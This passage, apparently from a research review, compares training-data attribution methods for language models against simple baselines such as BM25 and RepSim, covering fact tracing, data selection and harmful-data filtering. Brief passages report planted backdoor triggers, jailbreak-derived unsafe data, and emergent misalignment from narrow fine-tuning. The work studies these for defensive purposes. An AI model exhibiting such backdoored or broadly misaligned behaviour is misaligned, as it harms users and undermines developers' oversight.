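Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved are plausible indirect causes of the model's answers. The top passage for a query about Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema's native language gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage described a different person called Alemayehu, and the model may well associate that first name with Ethiopia. Other results look like errors, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which came from a podcast about comics and video games. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar retrieved more passages stating the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so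 BM25's lead may shrink with scale.

### Tests with less word overlap

Documents that state real facts usually name the same people and places as the query. To test methods without this overlap, Akyürek and colleagues also made a synthetic dataset of 5,000 invented entities, each with four names. For example, entity 3300 can appear as "entity-3300" or "entity-MMMCCC". BM25 treats "3300" and "MMMCCC" as unrelated words, but a model that has learned the facts may also have learned that both names refer to the same entity.

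This time TracIn beat BM25, with an MRR of 1.00 compared with 0.88, and 99.5% of its top ten results were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's. But TracIn was again reordering a short list. A method that wins on the short list might not win in a full search, although one that loses on it would also lose in a full search. Akyürek and colleagues therefore describe TracIn's figures as upper bounds.

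*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that also covers data selection and filtering, uses 20 pairs of entities and swaps one for the other in half of the relevant training answers. For the pair Italy and Canada, for example, the model trains on the false statement that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. The queries are new prompts to which the fine-tuned model gives the swapped answer, such as saying that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The correct documents are the altered training examples. The caciocavallo sentence shares only the answer and a few common words with the Ferrero query.

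Jiao and colleagues ran the same methods on a small version of FTRACE, Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark of real facts. The table gives Recall@50 for both. LESS is a gradient method that corrects for the optimiser.

| Method | Altered facts, Pythia 1B | Altered facts, Llama 1B | Altered facts, Llama 8B | FTRACE, Pythia 1B | FTRACE, Llama 1B | FTRACE, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.780 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
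| RepSim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.120 | 0.450 | 0.370 |
| GradDot | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.113 | 0.049 | 0.013 |
| GradSim | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.226 | 0.129 | 0.257 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.036 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run | 0.132 | 0.087 | not run |

BM25 goes from a large lead on FTRACE to last or second-to-last place on the altered facts. These results show that gradient methods can beat word matching, but much less clearly that they can beat simple baselines in general. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines once the overlap is gone, which is broader than their results support. On the 8-billion-parameter model, GradSim beat RepSim by 0.001, RepSim was well ahead of LESS and GradDot, and BM25 also beat GradDot. On Pythia, RepSim had the second-best MRR of any method.

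The task has also changed. No training document mentions where Pietro Ferrero died. The model gives the false answer because it has learned to replace Italy with Canada, and the test is whether a method can find the examples it learned this from. That is a reasonable test of attribution, but a method that does well on it won't necessarily find the source of an ordinary fact.

### Varying one property at a time

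FTRACE and the altered facts differ in their training data, their queries and what they count as a correct document, so it is hard to tell which difference reversed the ranking. Yu, Wang and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to separate such causes in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so the model could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents. They then changed the dataset's properties one at a time.

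In the first task, each fact is a made-up function that always returns the same value. The function's name and its value are both new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, such as tutorials and test files, and none of them contains the phrase "the output of", which the queries use, as in "The output of f2(67) is". In the second task, each fact is a rule for sorting objects into one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, according to a single property. For example, luggage with a red strap might go to Birch, and the query then uses the word "valise", which appears nowhere in training.

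The main experiments used 50 facts with 1 to 50 documents each. Yu and colleagues also made a version of the function task with distractors, which are one-line documents such as "The output of g2(31) is v2". These copy the wording of the query and end in the right answer but concern a different function. For a fact with $N$ documents, the score is Recall@N, the share of those documents ranked in the top $N$. Random choice scores at most 0.02.

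| Method | Functions, 1 document | Functions, 50 documents | With distractors, 1 document | With distractors, 50 documents | Sorting rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| RepSim | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
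| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| SOURCE | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| GradDot | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

TRAK's score falls from 0.88 to 0.07 as the number of documents per fact rises, while BM25 finds every document. Much of TRAK's drop comes from compressing the gradients to 4,000 numbers, the width used in its original paper. With 126,976 numbers, the score falls only to 0.51. TrackStar ran without two of its usual corrections, partly because the optimiser's record of gradient sizes was unavailable.

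Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps throughout, so adding documents per fact also reduced how often the model saw each document, from 200 times with one document per fact to 4 times with 50. Fewer passes might also change how much of each document shows up in the gradients, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of having more documents per fact. The number of facts mattered less for most methods, although with ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall on the function task fell from 0.67 with 50 facts to 0.22 with 100.

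BM25's perfect scores need just as much caution. Every function document contains the function's name, because the generation procedure rejected any that didn't, and no other document contains it. Searching for that one word therefore finds all the correct documents. In the sorting task, each rule has its own set of property words, which also appear in the query. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call for datasets in which word overlap isn't a reliable shortcut.

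The gradient methods' failure is still informative, because every document they had to find contained an unmistakable clue. The distractors, which copied the surface form of the query, lowered BM25's score by at most 0.11 but reduced the gradient methods' scores to nearly zero. There is little sign that the distractors helped the models answer correctly, though they could be considered real causes because they train the model to say "v2" after "the output of". Models trained with them answered 78% to 99% of questions correctly, depending on the number of documents, compared with 100% for models trained without them on at least five documents per fact.

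### Why gradient scores miss the answer

Language models normally train with cross-entropy, which is the loss $L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, $L_{\text{odds}} = -\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Differentiating both with respect to the parameters gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{odds}} = -\left(\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right)\nabla p = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

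and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy multiplies each token's gradient by $1-p$. If a fine-tuned model gives the answer token in a document a probability of 0.99 and a filler word 0.2, the factors are 0.01 and 0.8, so the filler gets 80 times as much weight. The better the model has learned the fact, the less the token that states it contributes to the document's score. Akyürek and colleagues had earlier described a related problem they call saturation, in which the query's own gradient is close to zero because the model already knew the answer before fine-tuning.

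Standard methods make this worse by averaging over all of a document's tokens. A typical function document has about 250 tokens, only a few of which carry the fact, while the distractors have about 12, so the answer makes up a much larger share of their average. TRAK also multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. That weight was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors and less than 0.01 for the documents the model had memorised, so a distractor came first for every query.

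Yu and colleagues made two changes, computing the training documents' gradients from the log-odds and scoring each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one experiment with distractors and 50 documents per fact, GradDot's recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top tokens, 0.35 with only the log-odds, and 1.00 with both. Averaged over the three settings, recall for the six methods that allow both changes rose by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (GradDot).

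With both changes, GradDot and EK-FAC matched BM25 on the function task and slightly beat it when there were distractors. GradDot ignores the Hessian, so the choice of loss mattered more on this task than the curvature approximation that much of the research has focused on. On the sorting rules, the best gradient method reached only 0.55, while BM25 stayed at 1.00. TrackStar still did poorly with distractors, even after the changes.

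Replacing the loss departs from the theory of influence functions. The model was trained on cross-entropy, so the formula for the effect of removing a document should use the cross-entropy gradient. The log-odds version instead gives a document credit for things the model has already learned. Only retraining can show whether this identifies causes better.

### Deleting what each method finds

Yu and colleagues ran such a retraining test on FTRACE. They fine-tuned a small mT5 model and picked 50 facts it had learned. The dataset marks 11,522 examples as supporting these facts. They used each method to select the same number of examples, up to 11,522 out of about 1.56 million, and retrained the model without them.

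They compared the results with models retrained on the full data, which got only 86% of the 50 facts right. Park and colleagues, who devised the test, had used 100% as the baseline. Much of the 12% fall they reported after deleting the marked texts might therefore come from retraining with a new seed.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell. The last column gives the fall on thousands of other facts of the same kinds, such as other people's birthplaces.

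| What was deleted | Share of marked examples deleted | Fall after 2,000 deletions | Fall after 11,522 deletions | Fall on related facts after 11,522 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 9 | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 13 | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 13 | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, both changes | 28% | 20 | 46 | 13.9 |
| GradDot, as published | 8% | 3 | 7 | 3.1 |
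| GradDot, both changes | 18% | 11 | 23 | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 76% | 3 | 15 | 2.4 |
| All marked examples | 100% | 4 | 9 | 1.1 |

Deleting every example marked as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. EK-FAC with both changes found 28% of those examples, but deleting the examples it selected lowered accuracy by 46 points. This is much stronger evidence than tail-patch that good retrieval and causal influence differ, because the models were fine-tuned without the deleted examples. Part of the reason may be that mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, so fine-tuning may have taught it how to answer a kind of question more than the individual facts.

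The last column supports that explanation. EK-FAC's deletions also damaged related facts, by 14 points, which suggests that some of the deleted examples taught a general pattern, such as how to complete a sentence about a birthplace. Subtracting the damage to related facts as a rough correction leaves EK-FAC with a smaller but still clear lead, with an effect on the chosen facts of 32 points compared with 13 for BM25.

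The gradient methods did less well on this test as published. At the largest deletion, removing the examples that BM25 selected hurt the model more than removing those selected by either TRAK or GradDot. The differences are uncertain, because BM25's figure comes from three retrained models and has a standard error of 5 points. But in this experiment, neither gradient method had a clear advantage over word matching, even on the causal question it was designed to answer.

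Jiao and colleagues found the same gap between retrieval and influence in a smaller retraining experiment on FTRACE. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LESS had a Recall@50 of 0.036 and BM25 had 0.866. The model still answered 29% of the questions correctly when it was retrained without LESS's top ten examples, and 39% when it was retrained without BM25's. On the altered facts, deleting GradSim's top examples reduced the rate of false answers to 1%, compared with 20% for RepSim and 27% for BM25, although GradSim and RepSim had almost identical retrieval scores. These results are averaged over five rounds of answering but apparently not over repeated training, so some of the differences could be training noise.

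### Taking the evidence out of the corpus

Retraining can also establish the correct documents before anyone runs an attribution method. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* with GPT-2-type models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all training sentences with a particular property, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these queries, there is good reason to think the removed sentences taught the first model the answer.

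The property was either a fact or one of four points of grammar, such as "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". Grammar was much easier to isolate than facts. Removing the sentences about a fact lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points on facts that the corpus covered. This left 52 usable facts from a general corpus and 261 from Wikipedia.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared BM25 with GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC. For each query, they took a sentence's score for the right version and subtracted its score for a wrong version. They measured precision as the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

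| Setting | Best precision of the influence methods | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in "which" questions | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% | lower |
| "Himself" and "herself" | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

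The subtraction largely explains why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that BM25 is better at finding statements of facts. Suppose the right version is "Paris is in France" and the wrong one is "Paris is in Germany". BM25 adds up a score for each word, so "Paris", "is" and "in" cancel out, leaving only a preference for sentences that mention France and not Germany. BM25 then no longer favours sentences that also mention Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the right version alone, as one would in practice, BM25 improved substantially. For reflexives, the subtraction helps BM25 because it leaves only "himself" or "herself", the word that defines the correct sentences.

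The low precision of the influence methods on facts is also hard to interpret. With the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and only 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences with both as correct. But for less common names, they had also removed sentences that mentioned just one, so some of the sentences counted as wrong may have helped teach the model the fact. Others are probably noise, such as the fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which may rank highly because scaling gradients to unit length gives each word in a short sentence more weight. All these results come from a single training seed and a sample of about 5 million sentences.

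### When the comparison is fair

BM25 is a fair competitor whenever a method is meant to find documents that state a fact, for example so that someone can check the model's answer against its source. Documents about Marie Curie usually name her, and an attribution method can use that clue just as BM25 can. BM25's win over TrackStar on the 365 million passages is the best evidence here, because Chang and colleagues didn't construct that collection and many of its passages must share names with a query without stating the fact. A paper that proposes a gradient method for this purpose without comparing it to BM25 has probably left out the strongest competitor.

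In CATT, on the other hand, the dataset is built so that matching words in the query is enough to find the correct documents. BM25's perfect score on the function task is therefore very little evidence of how well word matching would work on ordinary text, where names are ambiguous and documents refer to people as "she" or "the physicist". Anyone building a benchmark can check for this problem by ranking documents on the query's rarest word alone. If this finds nearly all the correct ones, BM25's score mostly reflects how the dataset was made.

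The opposite problem arises when the designers remove nearly all the shared words, as with the altered facts, or when the scoring rule cancels out their effect. BM25 is then likely to do poorly, so beating it is weak evidence for a new method. RepSim or an embedding search is a better baseline in these cases, since neither requires the two texts to share words.

BM25's retrieval score is mostly irrelevant to claims about which documents caused a model's output. The useful comparison is how much the model changes when it is retrained without the documents each method picks. BM25 still belongs in that comparison. In the CATT experiments, it took seconds on an ordinary processor, while the EK-FAC runs took up to 39 hours on a GPU. On FTRACE, when the largest number of documents was deleted, removing BM25's picks hurt the model at least as much as removing those of two of the three gradient methods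 in their published form.

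## Do simple baselines also compete in data selection, filtering and classification?

Developers can also use attribution scores to choose training data, adding documents that help with a task or deleting ones that cause harmful behaviour. The baselines for this use include text classifiers, BM25, RepSim and random selection. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in which simple similarity measures matched influence functions, a gradient method, on text classification. Later tests on larger language models have mostly had similar results, though attribution has done better in some tests that retrain the model.

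### Choosing pretraining data

Jiao and colleagues made data selection one of the three tasks in DATE-LM. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text and saved it after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. They then used each method to select 100,000 passages from a pool of one million, and trained the saved model on those passages for 200 steps.

Most methods selected training passages meant to help with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The exceptions were random selection and EDU, a classifier that rates how educational a document is. MATES, an attribution method, trains a small language model to predict how much one training step on a passage would help. The table gives average accuracy on seven other tasks, mostly science questions and common-sense reasoning, and total compute relative to training on a random selection.

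| Method | Accuracy, 10,000-step model | Accuracy, 30,000-step model | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| RepSim | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| GradSim | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13× |
| EDU | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

The compute figures differ because the pool is ten times the size of the selection. GradSim computes a gradient for every passage in the pool, which takes as much compute as training on all of them, or ten times as much as training on the selection. RepSim needs only the forward pass, which takes about a third of GradSim's compute.

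Every method beat random selection. Repeating a run with a new seed changes the average by up to 0.1 points, so BM25, RepSim and GradSim are effectively tied at both stages, and GradSim's extra compute brought no measurable gain. MATES and EDU are also effectively tied for first place at the early stage. At the later stage, the EDU classifier leads GradSim by 0.37 points, but more than half of that lead comes from one task, OpenBookQA, so it is weak evidence that EDU is better in general.

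The comparison slightly favours all the other methods over random choice. To make the selections more varied, Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores, tried four noise levels for each method and reported the best result. Taking the best of four runs raises the result a little even if all four settings are equally good. But results differ by only about 0.1 points between seeds, so this can't explain leads of 0.3 to 1.0 points.

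Better estimates of influence might not have helped much. Jiao and colleagues also tested a very compute-intensive version of MATES, which trains on an example for one step and measures the change on the reference task. It reached 50.36 at the later stage, below EDU. The choice of reference task is more likely the problem, because passages that help a model finish LAMBADA's sentences may not help it answer science questions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues more generally that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the ones it should see next.

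### Choosing fine-tuning data

For fine-tuning, Jiao and colleagues gave each method a few examples of the task on which the model would be tested, which was MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) or BBH (reasoning). Each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction-and-response pairs, and the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its selection.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Total compute |
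|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, average of three draws | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| Random choice, range | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| RepSim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| GradSim | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

Both gradient methods scored below the random average on all three tasks. RDS+ was the only method that beat every random draw on more than one task. This variant of RepSim, introduced by Ivison and colleagues in 2025, averages the activations over all of a text's tokens instead of using only the last token's. Jiao and colleagues note that their result agrees with Ivison and colleagues' comparison. However, they ran LESS with one checkpoint instead of the three used in its original paper, so the full method might do better.

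Random selection would compare even better at equal compute. All the methods selected the same number of examples, but GradSim and LESS used 11 times as much total compute as random selection. With that much compute, a developer could train on about 110,000 random examples, more than half of the pool. The table doesn't include such a run, so even RDS+'s lead doesn't show that selecting data was the best use of the compute. Selection is easier to justify if a developer can reuse the stored gradients or activations for several tasks.

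### Filtering harmful examples

In DATE-LM's filtering task, attribution methods must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Jiao and colleagues ran it with three sources of unsafe text: ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench. They gave each method 10 to 30 further unsafe examples as queries. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every safe one and about 0.01 or lower for a random ranking.

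In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 safe look-alikes, which are harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers often include such refusals in training data to make models safer, so a filter shouldn't delete them. The table gives averages over the three sources.

| Method | Pythia 1B | With refusals | Llama 1B | With refusals | Llama 8B | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.672 | 0.498 | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
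| LESS | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| GradSim | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| GradDot | 0.522 | 0.326 | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.313 | 0.609 | 0.334 | not run | not run |

The classifiers' scores don't depend on the model. WildGuard scored 0.827 without the refusals and 0.817 with them, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.782 and 0.766. OpenAI's moderation tool scored only 0.269 even without the refusals.

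Attribution methods did better in some cases. On JailbreakBench without refusals, every gradient method scored at least 0.999 on the two smaller models, compared with 0.989 for WildGuard. Adding the refusals cut those scores to between 0.37 and 0.60, while WildGuard still scored 0.972. A refusal shares the request, the topic and much of the vocabulary of a harmful answer, and the attribution methods often failed to distinguish the two. RepSim had the same weakness, so gradients alone don't explain it.

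The choice of queries matters even more. Explaining a model's behaviour would normally mean using its own unsafe responses as the queries. When Jiao and colleagues did this with Pythia, the gradient methods' scores on JailbreakBench fell from near perfect to between 0.002 and 0.007, no better than a random ranking. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients. The good detection scores therefore show that attribution methods can find more examples like the ones supplied, which is a form of search, but they are much weaker evidence that the methods can trace a model's own harmful output to its source.

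Attribution did better when the test involved retraining. For each of four methods, Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe, fine-tuned again, and had GPT-4o judge the new model's responses. The methods were LESS, RepSim, WildGuard and GradSafe, a detector that compares gradients. LESS produced the lowest rate of fully harmful responses in all nine combinations of three models and three sources of unsafe data. On ToxicChat with the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, the rate was 40.7% without filtering, 29.3% after RepSim's deletions, 27.3% after WildGuard's and 22.7% after LESS's.

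The individual figures are noisy. On JailbreakBench, RepSim's deletions apparently raised the 8-billion-parameter model's harmful rate from 60% to 74%, and it's hard to see why removing harmful examples would do that. But LESS came first in all nine comparisons, which would happen only about once in 260,000 attempts if the four methods were equally good and the noise independent. So its advantage is probably real, even though WildGuard was better at detecting unsafe text in most cases. LESS may have found the unsafe examples that affected the model most. However, Jiao and colleagues report this test only for the data without refusals. With refusals present, LESS might delete many of them and make the model less safe.

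### RepSim against influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared RepSim with a plain gradient product and two other gradient methods, LiSSA and DataInf, which also approximate the inverse Hessian. For a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the table shows how often each method's top-ranked training example was of the right kind.

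| What the top example should be | Three gradient methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, when 50% of the data is harmful | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful, when 8% of the data is harmful | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| The same emotion, out of five | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| The same sentence transformation, out of ten | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| The same type of arithmetic problem, out of ten | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
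| The same backdoor trigger, with one trigger in the data | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| The same backdoor trigger, with five triggers in the data | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, all three gradient methods ranked a harmful one first less often than the 8% expected by chance. RepSim ranked a harmful example first almost every time, but its top 20 included only 51% of the 20 harmful examples on Llama and 16% on a second model, Mistral. The gradient methods found between 10% and 14%.

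Most of these tasks reward similarity directly, much as the identical class test does, which suits RepSim. The backdoor result is more convincing because the researchers planted the cause. Li, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better results on the emotion and sentence tasks, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This supports RepSim for choosing data, but it doesn't test the effect of removing the examples.

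Their explanations for the failure are less persuasive than the results. One is that the Hessian of a large model has few directions with any curvature, so that damping makes the inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I$$

The Hessian would then have almost no effect along flat directions, but its damped inverse would still shrink gradients along sharply curved ones. A few such directions can greatly affect the scores if the training gradients lie mostly along them, which is likely because many approximations build the Hessian from those same gradients. Still, LiSSA's scores were usually within a percentage point of the plain gradient product's, so its correction did very little in these experiments.

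Li, Zhao and colleagues also argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on benign data moved the parameters by the same distance (0.13), but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. However, an influence function also depends on the direction of the parameter change, so equal distances don't imply equal influence scores.

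The choice of gradient methods probably explains some of the gap, because none of the three scales gradients to unit length. In DATE-LM's filtering task, scaling improved the gradient product in all six combinations of model and dataset version, but RepSim still beat the scaled version in all six. Better gradient methods would therefore probably narrow RepSim's lead without removing it.

### What random choice controls for

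Random choice can be a weak or a strong baseline, depending on the pool it draws from. It was weak in an experiment by Quirke and colleagues, who took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from a collection of hazardous biology text. They then used MAGIC to score how much each token contributed to the model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

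This is good evidence that MAGIC can tell useful tokens from average ones. But many random tokens are common words, and some come from the 15% of the text unrelated to the biology collection, so a list of technical terms might also easily beat random deletion. The reported 21-fold difference sounds larger than it is because the random effect was close to zero.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used a stricter control. They ran TrackStar on 5.68 million documents from the training data of OLMo3-7B, an open model, and sorted them into 24 topics. For each topic, they had the model unlearn the highest-scoring documents, which means training it further to weaken what it learned from them. They compared the loss of accuracy with the loss after unlearning random documents from the same topic. They also included a random draw from the whole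 corpus, which makes it possible to split the total effect in two:

$$\gamma_{\text{attribution}} - \gamma_{\text{corpus}} = (\gamma_{\text{topic}} - \gamma_{\text{corpus}}) + (\gamma_{\text{attribution}} - \gamma_{\text{topic}})$$

Each $\gamma$ is the fall in accuracy after unlearning documents chosen by attribution, at random from the topic, or at random from the corpus. The first bracket is the effect of choosing the right topic, which a topic classifier could also do. Only the second bracket measures what attribution adds by choosing particular documents within the topic. Matlin and colleagues estimated it from 72 pairs of runs for each of four benchmarks:

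| Benchmark | Extra fall in accuracy, median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (reasoning about social situations) | 1.60 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Attribution clearly helped on SocialIQA. Its effect was small and uncertain on the two MMLU benchmarks, and on ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage.

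Even this test probably favours TrackStar, for much the same reason that the tail-patch test favours gradient methods. Unlearning documents whose gradients align with the benchmark's should raise its loss, whether or not the model learned the skill from them. The SocialIQA result is therefore weaker evidence than retraining would give. The poor results on the other three benchmarks are more striking, because TrackStar had no clear advantage on a test that favours it.

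### When the documents don't show the behaviour

A harmful answer in the training data is usually recognisable as harmful, so a good classifier can find it without any information about the model. Attribution is more useful when the documents that cause a behaviour don't resemble it.

A possible case is research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jaburi and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses from a misaligned model and had a language model rate how misaligned each one was. They turned the ratings into a loss so that they could compute gradients for behaviour that has no single correct answer, then removed the training data that attribution identified as the cause. Removing that data reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with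 WildGuard, and in some cases more. Jaburi also co-wrote the paper by Quirke and colleagues, so the account is not independent.

Matching a dedicated classifier is a good result, because attribution worked without anyone specifying what kind of training text to look for. That would be useful to a developer who sees bad behaviour but doesn't know what caused it. But WildGuard's success means that much of the responsible data was recognisably harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that attribution can find causes a reader would miss.

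Grammar provides a better test. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing it. In an example from Sindlinger and colleagues, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to say "the boy hurt himself". For each of 15 patterns, Dai and colleagues used hand-written rules to identify the sentences that showed the pattern directly, and kept those in the training data. They ranked the rest with EK-FAC, deleted the top 60,000 (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained small models from scratch.

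Their random control matched each deleted sentence with a random one of the same length and with similarly common words. Deleting EK-FAC's choices lowered accuracy more than deleting the matched sentences for all 15 patterns and all five starting models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. EK-FAC's choices also mattered more than the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. Deleting the sentences EK-FAC chose for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

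The cases so far suggest that reading the documents is enough when the behaviour is visible in them, and that attribution needs to be shown to help when it isn't. Dai and colleagues come closest to showing this, because they retrained the models and tested them on sentence pairs not used in the selection. However, the largest effects generally came from patterns the original models had barely learned, and the models had only 67 million parameters.

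Dai and colleagues also left out some plausible competitors. They compared EK-FAC only with BM25, random choice and, for five of the patterns, sentences that contained the pattern. The sentences EK-FAC found met some of the grammatical conditions in the hand-written rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of matched random sentences. A program that searched for partial matches to those rules might have found many of the same sentences without computing any gradients, and RepSim might have found them too.

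## How do good methods become weak baselines?

Readers can easily notice when a paper leaves out BM25 or RepSim, but it is much harder to notice when a paper runs a strong baseline badly. Suppose a paper reports an LDS of 0.4 for its own method and 0.2 for EK-FAC. The EK-FAC score may be low because the code contains an error or the damping was badly chosen. The researchers may have run a version that needs less compute, such as one that covers only some layers, and still called it EK-FAC. The model may also violate the assumptions behind influence functions, for example because training stopped early.

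Papers rarely report which of these causes applies, although the consequences differ. If the cause is a bug or a poor damping value, the comparison is wrong but fixable. A version that uses less compute may be a fair choice on a small budget, but its score is weak evidence of how well the full method performs. If the model violates the method's assumptions, the low score is real but applies only to models of that kind.

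### How much the settings matter

The best evidence on settings comes from Wang and colleagues, who measured how much a method's settings change its LDS. They tested TracIn, TRAK, LoGRA and the original influence function, for which they either inverted the last layer's Hessian directly or used one of two iterative procedures, conjugate gradient and LiSSA. The models were a small network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-2 (two classes of CIFAR-10), and GPT-2 trained on WikiText-2. They varied one or two settings at a time, kept the rest at the original papers' defaults, and calculated each LDS from 50 retrained models.

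Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. With conjugate gradient, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the influence function's LDS. This shows how much a careless choice can lower the score, but it isn't evidence against the usual choice, since 0.01 was already the default.

TRAK's default damping is zero, which seems to explain why Park and colleagues found that its LDS falls when the random projection keeps too many dimensions. The drop was puzzling because a larger projection preserves more of each gradient. Wang and colleagues found that at 8,192 dimensions TRAK does poorly with little damping, but that once the damping is tuned, more dimensions give a better LDS.

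For example, suppose there are two directions, a steep one with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0.0001. The query gradient and a training gradient each have a component of 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one, and the flat component is mostly noise. The score is the sum, over both directions, of the product of the two gradients' components divided by the curvature plus the damping.

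| Damping | Steep direction adds | Flat direction adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

Without damping, half of the score is noise. A larger projection keeps more of these flat directions, so the damping matters more.

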